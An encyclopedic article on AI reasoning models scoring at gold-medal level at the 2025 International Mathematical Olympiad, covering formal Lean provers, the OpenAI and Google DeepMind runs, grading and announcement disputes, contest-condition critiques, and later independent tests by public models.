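# AI reasoning models at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

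## The contest and the formal-language systems

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Each scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the cutoff for a human gold medal. The IMO gives medals only to human contestants, so "gold-medal level" means a score at or above that year's cutoff. The best AI result a year earlier came from systems that wrote proofs as computer code, relied on people to translate the problems into code, and ran for days.

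### How the contest works

The IMO, first held in 1959, is a yearly competition for pre-university students. Each country sends a team of up to six, who sit two sessions of four and a half hours on consecutive days. Each session has three problems, worth seven points each. Contestants sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. They require no university mathematics, but they do require a proof, and a correct answer without one earns few points.

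Volunteer mathematicians called coordinators do the official grading. Evan Chen, a US olympiad coach who coordinated in both years, describes the work in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, written under the pen name vEnhance (2025). Before seeing any student's script, the coordinators for a problem solve it themselves and agree on a marking scheme, which sets the points for each kind of partial progress. They later meet the leader of each national team, who makes the best honest case for the students' scores. The schemes are internal documents. Most scripts for Chen's 2024 problem earned 0, 1 or 7 points. The scheme for his 2025 problem was so harsh that he several times had to call over a colleague to confirm it to a team leader.

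No fixed score earns a medal. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the rule, which limits medals to half of the contestants unless two-thirds of the jury agree to exceed that, and asks for gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* page lists 630 contestants from 110 countries in 2025, with 72 gold medals, 104 silver and 145 bronze, and cutoffs of 35, 28 and 19 points. The total of 321 medals is six more than half the number of contestants, and the 72 golds exceed the one-sixth share of about 53 because many contestants tied at the gold cutoff. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* for Switzerland gives a score of 35 a rank of 27, so 26 contestants scored higher and 46 scored exactly 35. The jury could therefore award 26 golds or 72, but no number in between.

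The cutoff therefore depends on how hard the paper was and how the scores clustered. It was 24 in 2021 and 29 in 2024, and before 2025 it had last reached 35 in 2005. With the cutoff at 35, a system that could not solve Problem 6 would have dropped to silver by losing a single point on any of the other five problems.

Problem 6 asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and each column. Few contestants solved it in full, and five had perfect scores overall. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* for China, which finished first, shows two full solutions and 21 of a possible 42 points on the problem. The Swiss team scored one point on it and the British team none. Three of the six British students scored seven on each of the other five problems, as did the two AI systems.

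### Proofs in prose and proofs in code

Contestants submit natural-language proofs, which are arguments in ordinary mathematical prose that a reader has to follow and judge. For example, a natural-language proof that the sum of two even integers is even could read, "If a and b are even, then a = 2m and b = 2n for some integers m and n, so a + b = 2(m + n), which is even."

A formal proof expresses the same argument as code that a program checks line by line. Most of the formal systems discussed here use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. In Lean the example might read:

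```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : ℤ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn]; ring⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem. The two `obtain` lines name m and n, and the last line uses m + n as the required k and a built-in routine for the remaining algebra. Commands like these are called tactics. Lean keeps a list of goals, which are the statements still to be proved. Each tactic changes the list, and the proof is complete when the list is empty.

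Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody needs to read it to know that the reasoning is sound. This matters even more for training than for grading, because a computer can check millions of attempts without a human marker. Models that work in prose can produce plausible but wrong steps, and no equally reliable check exists for them. However, people have written far more mathematics in prose than in Lean, so formal systems have little human work to learn from.

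The other difficulty is translating the problems into Lean. Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, but not whether that statement means the same as the problem on the exam paper. Joseph Myers, who wrote the medal analysis, chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems and wrote Lean versions of many candidates himself. On the Lean users' forum, he warned that formal statements have a significant chance of containing mistakes if nobody has yet tested them by formalising a solution. He was writing in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a thread started by Wieser (2024), a member of Google DeepMind's team.

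### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaProof was the leading formal system of 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) outlined the method, and the full paper appeared in *Nature* on 12 November 2025 (Nature Asia, 2025). David Silver, one of the project's leaders, explained some of the missing steps in a talk that Jason Rute summarised in the forum thread.

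To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind first adapted a Gemini language model to translate problem statements from prose into Lean. The model translated about one million problems, producing several Lean versions of each. Many of these translations must have been wrong, but the errors did less harm than they might have because the system tried both to prove and to disprove every statement. A mistranslated problem was therefore still a usable exercise even if it was false. Training required translations of only the problem statements, not of human solutions.

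The search for proofs worked one tactic at a time. A language model suggested tactics for the current goals, Lean applied them, and each result became a new starting point for the search. The algorithm came from AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with sets of goals replacing board positions and tactics replacing moves.

AlphaProof then trained on each proof that Lean accepted. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training shifts it towards the attempts that score well. The score was exact because Lean checked every proof. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the contest, and learning from the ones it solved allowed it to solve harder ones.

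The last step took place during the contest. For each problem, the system generated variants, tried to prove or disprove them, and trained on its successes until it could solve the original. Variants help because a system can't learn from a hard problem while every attempt fails, but some variants will be easy enough to prove. This step presumably used much of the computing time, although the company's 2024 account gives no breakdown.

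A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry, using its own specialised language instead of Lean. A language model proposed extra points and lines to add to the figure, and a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of deduction, worked out what followed. On Problem 4 of 2024, the model added a point E on the line BI such that the angle AEB is a right angle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which led to the conclusion. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first AlphaGeometry. Myers noted from the later technical paper that the system's language could not express problems with inequalities or a variable number of points.

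### The 2024 result

Between them the two systems solved four problems out of six.

| Problem (2024) | Area | Task | Solved by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Find all real numbers with a given property | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | Find all pairs of positive integers with a given property | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Prove a pattern in an infinite sequence | Neither | 0 |
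| 4 | Geometry | Prove that two angles sum to 180° | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Find the fewest attempts that guarantee crossing a grid | Neither | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | Find the smallest possible value of a constant | AlphaProof | 7 |

The total of 28 was in the silver range, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Only five students solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year. Myers and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers scored the solutions under the IMO's rules.

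The comparison with a silver medallist needs a large qualification, as people pointed out at once, because the systems had far more time than the students. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician prominent in the Lean community, asked in the forum thread whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. Scientific American reported that some of the problems took more than 60 hours, while students had nine hours in total, and quoted Gowers as writing that human competitors with that much time "would undoubtedly have scored higher". Problem 4 was the only one that Google DeepMind clearly placed within the time limit. AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds after receiving the formal version, but its seven points alone would have been well short of that year's bronze cutoff of 16. The reported times also exclude the work of the experts who translated the problems by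 hand.

The mathematics was still real. Buzzard himself wrote that the result was far ahead of anything before it, and Gowers said much the same. But the result showed what a formal system could prove with a lot of computing, and was only loose evidence of how the system would do as a contestant.

The proofs were valid but very odd. Floris van Doorn, another Lean expert, found that AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12, before it has introduced any variables. The entire argument is in the base case, and the induction step is treated as trivial. AlphaProof was rewarded for proofs that Lean accepted, so a pointless step did no harm if the proof still checked. Lean experts on the project added comments by hand so that people could follow the published versions.

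It is less clear why the system solved neither combinatorics problem. Scientific American suggested that such problems might be very difficult to translate into Lean, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Wieser confirmed that formal statements of Problems 3 and 5 existed and that the team had not released them. The length of the proofs is a more plausible explanation, since an argument that a person conveys with a picture and a sentence can take pages of code. Myers finished his own Lean solution to Problem 5 in November 2024, and it was longer than any IMO solution then in the two main Lean collections. His solution to Problem 3, a month later, was longer still.

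### Problems that ask for an answer

In four of the six 2024 problems, contestants had to find an answer and then prove it correct. Such problems are awkward for formal systems like Lean, which checks proofs of complete statements. A problem worded with "determine" has no complete statement to prove until someone supplies the answer.

Problem 1 asked for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. A translator who includes that answer in the Lean statement reveals part of the solution, which members of the forum called "easy mode". The translator can instead write that the set of all such α equals a blank, and let the system fill it in. But the system could then fill the blank with a restatement of the question, "the set of all α with this property", and Lean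 would accept it. A human marker would give that zero, but it is hard to write code that distinguishes such a restatement from an answer like "the even integers".

AlphaProof worked with the answer left blank, under some technical restrictions on what could fill it. According to Rute's summary of the talk, Gemini proposed candidate answers and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Gowers remarked that the system generated many candidates and eliminated a lot of them with easy counterexamples. This works well when wrong answers can be disproved quickly, but less well for problems about games or strategies. Wieser pointed out that simulation can suggest a good line of play in such problems, but can't prove that it works without covering every possible reply.

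The 2025 paper had several such problems. Problem 3 asked for the smallest constant in an inequality. Problem 5 asked which values of a parameter let each of two players win a game, and Problem 6 was a tiling question (Chen, 2025, *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*). A system that writes in prose has no special difficulty with these problems, because it states its answer and argues for it as a student does.

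Google DeepMind had already tried a natural-language system, based on Gemini, in 2024. It ran the system on the same problems as its formal systems and reported only that the results "showed great promise", with no score. Thang Luong led both that work and the company's 2025 effort. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, present the move to natural language as the main advance over the previous year, with the new model reading the official problem texts directly and finishing within the time limit.

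### The formal entries of 2025

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, by Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA, lists a series of Lean provers that followed AlphaProof and steadily raised scores on the standard tests of formal proving. One of them, Seed Prover from the Chinese company ByteDance, reached silver-medal level at the 2025 IMO and later, with more attempts, raised its total to five solved problems. Harmonic, a US start-up, also reported formal solutions to five.

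Formal systems solved as many problems as the two prose systems that year, but Seed Prover's extra attempts make its final total a poor guide to what it would have scored under contest conditions. The formal solutions were easier to check. Anyone with a copy of Lean could check the proofs, and only the translated problem statements needed a human reader, whereas experts had to read every line of the proofs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

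## What the two companies reported, and who checked it

Both companies published their proofs, so anyone who can follow olympiad mathematics can check them. Neither published a technical paper with them. The companies described their methods in a Google blog post, posts by OpenAI staff on X and a few interviews. The only evidence for the conditions under which the systems worked is the companies' own statements.

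### The two runs

Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's result on X on 19 July 2025, in posts that Willison (2025) reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The system was an experimental reasoning model, a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. It worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without internet access or tools such as Lean.

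Wei attributed the result to new reinforcement learning methods and to more test-time compute, the computing done while a model works on a problem. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Lean supplied that score for AlphaProof. In a contest with short numerical answers, a program can compare the model's answer with the right one, but a prose proof has no answer key. Noam Brown, who worked with Wei, wrote that the team had developed techniques for such "hard-to-verify tasks", but he did not explain them. The team's third member, Sheryl Hsu, came closest to an explanation in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), where she listed "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the project's general-purpose achievements. That may mean a model graded attempts during training, though she gave no details.

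According to Brown, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, thought for seconds, its Deep Research system for minutes, and the new model for hours. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he said the team had also scaled up parallel computing, with "a multi-agent component" that he would not describe further.

The run began at about one in the morning, after the contestants had finished and the organisers had posted the problems. People could already discuss the problems online, so the ban on internet access mattered. Hsu monitored the systems' stability, while Wei read the model's partial progress and checked the finished proofs by hand before the graders saw them.

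Luong and Lockhart write that Google DeepMind's model used a feature called parallel thinking to explore several possible solutions at once and combine them before answering. They trained this version of Gemini with reinforcement learning on additional data for multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. They also gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. They thank 50 named experts for "data and evaluations", so the system probably relied a good deal on people who could write or judge olympiad proofs. Even so, Luong told Axios that the model was "very close to the main Gemini model" (*Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025).

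| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unnamed experimental reasoning model | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Reported training | Reinforcement learning for hard-to-verify tasks; curated mathematical data | Reinforcement learning with extra reasoning and theorem-proving data |
| Extra help reported | None | Curated solutions; general hints |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
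| Tools or internet | None | None |
| Parallel work | Yes, details withheld | Yes, details withheld |
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |
| Style of proof | Terse and fragmentary | Polished prose |

OpenAI emphasised that its approach was general. Brown wrote that this was not an IMO-specific model, and his colleague Jerry Tworek wrote that the team had done very little IMO-specific work. The two companies' approaches probably differ less in this respect than Google's use of hints and curated solutions suggests, since Brown also wrote that OpenAI had spent months "collecting, curating, and training on high-quality math data". He did rule out retrieval, in which a system looks up documents while it works. Google's wording does not make clear whether Gemini could consult the curated solutions during the contest or only learned from them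 beforehand.

A general method can also produce a narrow model, as Andy Jiang pointed out in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a thread that Asher (2025) started on the Lean users' forum. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned by general techniques but could only play Go. OpenAI's techniques could be as general as Wei said and still have produced a model tuned to olympiad problems. Outsiders could not check this by trying the model on other tasks, because OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

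### The proofs, and the missing sixth

On Problem 6, OpenAI's model used a lot of computation and then returned "No answer". It lost few or no points by doing so, since partial credit on the hardest problems is difficult to earn. The researchers were still pleased with the response. Mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier models, when stuck, produced convincing but wrong arguments, leaving readers to search for the mistake. A system that writes proofs in prose is much more useful if it can tell when it has failed. But one unsolved problem is weak evidence that the model can do this reliably, and Brown said only that it admits ignorance "at least more frequently". Luong and Lockhart do not describe what Gemini produced for Problem 6.

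OpenAI's five finished proofs read very differently from Google's. Wei called his model's style "a little atrocious". The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs, but posted the originals for transparency. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected reactions in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), including Ernest Davis's remark that OpenAI's proofs resembled an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. Davis thought Google's could go into a textbook with little editing. In Asher's thread, Alex Meiburg preferred the clumsy style to that of models whose fluent proofs hide an invalid step behind a phrase like "by a standard result".

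The systems also sometimes took different mathematical approaches. Problem 1 is about a triangular array of points that n lines must cover. A line is "sunny" if it is parallel to none of the triangle's three sides, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny. OpenAI's proof used the approach most people would take, according to readers who commented on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a short post by one of the graders. It reduces the problem to a small triangle with three points on each side, then rules out exactly two sunny lines by checking cases. Google's proof established a more general lemma, which implies that exactly two sunny lines are impossible. One commenter found this so neat that they wondered whether Gemini's training data had included an equivalent problem, but they had no evidence.

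### What neither company disclosed

Neither company said how much computing power its run used, how many attempts its system made in parallel, or how the system arrived at the one proof that went to the graders. Commenters on the coordinator's post could not find the prompts either.

The first two omissions matter because the time limit restricts only elapsed time. A hundred copies of a model running for four and a half hours do 450 hours of work, and they do it faster than a person could. In Asher's thread, David Michael Roberts wondered how much energy the systems had used in their nine hours. Mowshowitz's newsletter includes a prediction, made with 80% confidence, that a run had cost over $1 million, but the prediction isn't based on disclosed figures.

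In *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a forum thread started by Jiang (2025), Joseph Myers argued on 28 June, before the contest, that if an AI makes several attempts at a problem, it should itself decide which ones deserve the coordinators' attention. If a company generates 100 attempts and has people pick the best, it adds human mathematical judgement to the system's own. Google's description of parallel thinking suggests that Gemini chose its own final proofs, and nothing the OpenAI team described points to human selection, but neither company explained the selection procedure.

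*DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, an article in Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that outsiders had little reason to assume the techniques would carry over to other kinds of problem, because neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier language models. That seems right about what the announcements established, but the lack of an explanation is not evidence that the techniques would fail elsewhere.

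### Who graded the proofs

OpenAI hired three former IMO medallists from outside the company to grade each proof, and a score became final only when all three agreed. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs and, according to Luong and Lockhart, used the same criteria as for the students. Luong drew this contrast in TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other* (2025), saying that an evaluation could support a claim of gold-medal level only if it followed the organisers' grading guideline.

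Myers had also anticipated that outside graders cannot apply the IMO's internal marking schemes, however well they know the contest. He advised companies to arrange for coordinators to mark their scripts after the human ones. In the same thread, Kevin Buzzard also wrote that coordinators should mark AI submissions, and that each system should submit one solution.

OpenAI's score of 35 points is unofficial but very probably right. Marking schemes matter mainly for incomplete solutions, where someone has to decide what a half-finished idea is worth. A complete and correct proof earns seven points under any scheme. But a single point deducted for a small gap would have put OpenAI below the gold level, and the compressed style of its proofs gave graders more to interpret. One participant in Jiang's thread found the proofs unreadable and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader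 was. However, the proofs were public, and many sceptical people read them. A commenter on the coordinator's post went through both companies' solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5, found them long-winded but valid, and expected each to earn seven points. Mowshowitz reasoned that somebody would have found any error that lost points.

Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's score of 35 points in a statement that Luong and Lockhart quoted. He reported that graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". Two days earlier, in the IMO's closing-day statement, he had said that "the IMO cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute used". He added that the IMO could not confirm that no humans were involved or that anyone could reproduce the results.

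These statements are about different things. The first is about the text of five proofs, which a coordinator can judge without knowing where they came from. Dolinar made the same distinction on closing day when he added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it. The second is about how the proofs were produced. Invigilators vouch for that at the human contest, but each AI company in effect supervised itself. Google acknowledged this limit in a note at the end of its announcement, stating that the IMO's review covered the answers and not the system, process or model. Official grading therefore gave Google better evidence for its score than OpenAI had, but no better evidence that its model kept to the time limit and worked without tools or human help.

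Some graders objected to calling the grading "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), written by a volunteer who helped to set and grade the problems, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". It argues that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from grading through channels that the coordination's leaders have endorsed. Both *IMO 2025* and *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describe AI company staff carrying laptops at the closing celebrations and asking graders to assess solutions on the spot. Such checks leave out the discussion among coordinators that keeps the marks consistent.

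Neither writer names the company with the laptops. Whatever happened at the party, Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's result. But Luong and Lockhart do not say how many coordinators read each proof or how they settled the marks, so it is hard to know how closely the process resembled the marking of the students' proofs.

### Tao's argument about contest conditions

The mathematician Terence Tao made a broader criticism, which would apply even if the proofs were graded perfectly. He argued that an AI system's ability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help it receives and on how its developers report the results.

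Tao used an imaginary IMO team to show how test conditions can change results. The team leader might give the students several days for each problem, or put them in a machine that fits months of thought into four and a half hours. He might rewrite the questions more conveniently, allow computer algebra and internet searches, or let all six students work together. He might steer them away from dead ends, submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none is any good. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that could not reliably reach bronze under normal conditions might reliably reach gold under some of these. Tao concluded that without a controlled test that the competing companies had not chosen themselves, people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models or between models and contestants. He declined to comment on any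 self-reported result whose methodology the developers had not disclosed beforehand, and added that his remarks were not aimed at any single company.

Several of his changes clearly did not apply in July 2025. Both systems read the original problems, and both companies reported using no tools. Other changes applied at least partly. Parallel computing resembles a combination of the time machine and the cooperating team, and Google's general hints are a mild form of the leader's advice. Neither company explained the selection of the best solution. Any company that does not announce its entry in advance could also withdraw silently, since the public would hear about a success but might never hear about a failure.

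Mowshowitz accepted that the objections were valid but thought they changed little. He argued that if AI systems can work in parallel in real use, it is fair to let them do so in a test. He also argued that almost any high-school student given all the advantages Tao described, except formal proof assistants, internet searches and hints that give away the first step, would still score close to zero. The format therefore matters mainly when comparing systems of roughly similar ability.

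Mowshowitz's argument supports the conclusion that the systems had real mathematical ability. It is a good answer to the claim that generous conditions explain the whole result, but Tao did not make that claim. His imaginary students were already good enough for an IMO team, and he was discussing the difference between bronze and gold. His argument remains a strong reason not to treat the systems' 35 points as equivalent to a student's. Similarly, the coordinator Evan Chen (vEnhance) was impressed by the progress since 2024 but found medal comparisons between people and computers more distracting than helpful.

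### The dispute over the announcements

The dispute began with an email that, according to Brown, the IMO sent OpenAI about two months before the contest, inviting it to take part in a formal version of the competition that used Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on natural language, and Brown wrote that nobody had approached the company about a natural-language option. Luong told TechCrunch that Google had been working with the organisers since the previous year.

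According to Mikhail Samin, who criticised OpenAI publicly, the companies cooperating with the IMO met its representatives in person on 16 July, the second and last day of the exams, and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. OpenAI was not one of those companies and contacted the IMO only after learning its score. Brown said an IMO board member then asked it to wait until after the award ceremony.

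The ceremony took place on Saturday 19 July. OpenAI announced its result at about 6pm local time (1am in California), between the ceremony and the closing party. According to *IMO 2025*, the students had received their medals less than an hour earlier. At the party, Myers spoke to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general, and with her permission reported that the jury and coordinators generally felt that announcements so close to the contest were "rude and inappropriate". He added that the coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony. He did not think any of the 91 coordinators on the Sunshine Coast had assessed OpenAI's proofs. On 20 July Buzzard called the early announcement "quite distasteful".

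Google published its results on Monday 21 July. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive for AI research, wrote that the company had waited because the IMO Board had originally asked "all AI labs" to hold off until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. He said Google now had permission to publish. Harmonic, the start-up with a formal system, kept to the later date, scheduling its announcement for 28 July.

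These accounts are mostly compatible. Brown wrote, in a post quoted by Willison, that nobody had asked OpenAI to announce later than it did. That can be true even if other companies had agreed to 28 July, because OpenAI had not attended the meeting. Myers was describing what coordinators thought proper, not a request that OpenAI had ignored.

The accounts do conflict on who received the request. Hassabis said it went to all AI labs, while Brown said OpenAI was asked only to wait for the ceremony. Harmonic wrote that the board had asked the companies "that participated" to wait, and *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune, also limits the request to the cooperating companies. These two accounts support Brown on whether OpenAI broke an instruction, but they do not rebut the complaint that OpenAI could easily have asked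 what the organisers wanted. Samin quoted a person involved in the cooperation who expected that the IMO would have included OpenAI in the meeting if the company had made contact in advance.

Google's announcement on 21 July came a week before the date that Harmonic and Reuters gave. Hassabis said Google had permission, which explains the earlier date, and OpenAI's announcement had presumably left little reason to keep Google waiting.

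*IMO 2025* criticises the coverage that followed for focusing heavily on the AI results instead of the students. The July 2025 committee minutes of the IOI (2025), the equivalent olympiad for programming, record a discussion of AI companies competing at its event. One member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning.

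## Independent tests and later repetitions

### How hard the problems were

The significance of the 35 points depends partly on how hard the 2025 problems were. Evan Chen, the US olympiad coach, rates problems on his Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used his ratings in its newsletter article *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) to argue that the result revealed little about new abilities.

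| Problem (2025) | Area | MOHS rating | Solved by both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 five problems had difficulty ratings of 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was one of only three problems in that period rated 50. The exam therefore had no problem rated between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability was most likely to show. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, but the 2025 exam had no comparable problem for the prose systems to attempt. Google had also reported in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US olympiad.

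Epoch AI credited the systems with reliability. Each had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, though no program can check this kind of work automatically.

### Problem 3 and Problem 6

Problem 3 had the highest rating of the five that the systems solved. It concerns functions f from the positive integers to the positive integers such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. The task is to find the smallest number c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n.

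Both AI systems followed the same route as most people, which is to put well-chosen values into the condition. The main steps are these:

1. Set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n), and since it divides the second term, it must also divide n^n. For a prime p, this makes f(p) a power of p, possibly 1.
2. Suppose f(p) is greater than 1 for some prime p. Setting a = p and applying Fermat's little theorem shows that p divides b − f(b) for every b. If this holds for infinitely many primes, b − f(b) must be 0, so f(n) = n for all n. If not, f(q) = 1 for every large prime q, and p divides q − 1 for all of them. No odd prime does that, so f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
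3. In the second case, f(n) is always a power of 2. If an odd prime r divided f(n), setting a = n and b = r would make r divide r^n − 1, which is impossible.
4. For odd n, f(n) is a power of 2 that divides the odd number n^n, so it is 1. For even n, set a = n and b = 3. Since f(3) = 1, f(n) divides 3^n − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 3^n − 1 is four times the largest power of 2 that divides n. For example, 3^4 − 1 = 80 = 16 × 5. So f(n) is at most 4n.

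It remains to show that no number below 4 works, and one example is enough. Let f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for every other even n. If a is odd, f(a) = 1, which divides every integer. If a is even but not 4, f(a) = 2, and b^a − f(b)^2 is even because b and f(b) are both odd or both even. If a = 4, then 16 must divide b^4 − f(b)^16. For odd b, b^4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16 and f(b) = 1, so 16 divides the difference. For even b, 16 divides both terms. The function therefore satisfies the condition, and f(4) = 4 × 4, so c = 4.

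Each step needs care, but the condition suggests most of the substitutions. Epoch AI described this as a "just do what's obvious" style and saw some of it in all five solved problems.

In Problem 6, the tiling problem, leaving the diagonal squares uncovered and filling the rest of each row with strips takes 4048 tiles, but the minimum is 2112. A solver has to find a much less obvious arrangement and prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles. Epoch AI inferred that no language model had found even the correct minimum.

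### Public models on the same problems

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests publicly available models on new competition problems before the solutions can enter their training data. The paper *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports how six models did on the 2025 IMO. Two judges independently graded each solution without knowing which model had written it. They used a marking scheme that the project's experts had devised to resemble the official one.

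Each model attempted the exam four times. For each problem in each attempt, it wrote 32 proofs, judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. The scores below are averages over the four attempts.

| Problem | MOHS rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
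| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total (of 42) | | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

No model that MathArena tested reached the bronze cutoff of 19 points. The top score was at first 13 points (about 31%), by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later 16 (just under 40%), by GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the contest, so its training data could in principle have included the problems.

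Even these scores depended heavily on the tournament used to select the proofs. One judge looked through some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without it.

The table supports Epoch AI's argument on Problem 3, where Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged five points out of seven. It fits less well with the claim that AI systems were already performing at the level of the other solved problems, since the best average was 0.3 on Problem 2 and 2.3 on Problem 1, which Chen rated the easiest.

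Chen's ratings describe difficulty for students, which differs from difficulty for models. In Problem 1, the reduction to a small triangle depends on seeing that one of the lines must run along a side and can be removed. Chen's solution does this in a sentence, while the OpenAI and Google systems both needed paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to a lack of spatial intuition. Full marks on Problems 1 and 2 were therefore a bigger step beyond the public models than the ratings suggest. This does not show whether the step required a better model or only a better way of using an existing one.

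### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tested the second possibility. They took public models, left them unchanged, and built a procedure around them:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer and tell it to offer partial results if it can't find a full proof.
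2. **Self-improve.** The model reviews its own draft and continues the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) on thinking per request and almost always used them all on the draft, so this step gave it a second allowance.
3. **Verify.** The same model, now with a verifier's instructions, checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
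4. **Correct.** The model revises the solution in response to the report, sometimes after an extra review has removed mistaken complaints. The new version goes back to the verifier.
5. **Accept or reject.** The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

The pipeline solved Problems 1 to 5 but failed on Problem 6, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. On Problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the obvious but incorrect answer of 4048 tiles. Its proof that this was the minimum wrongly assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares.

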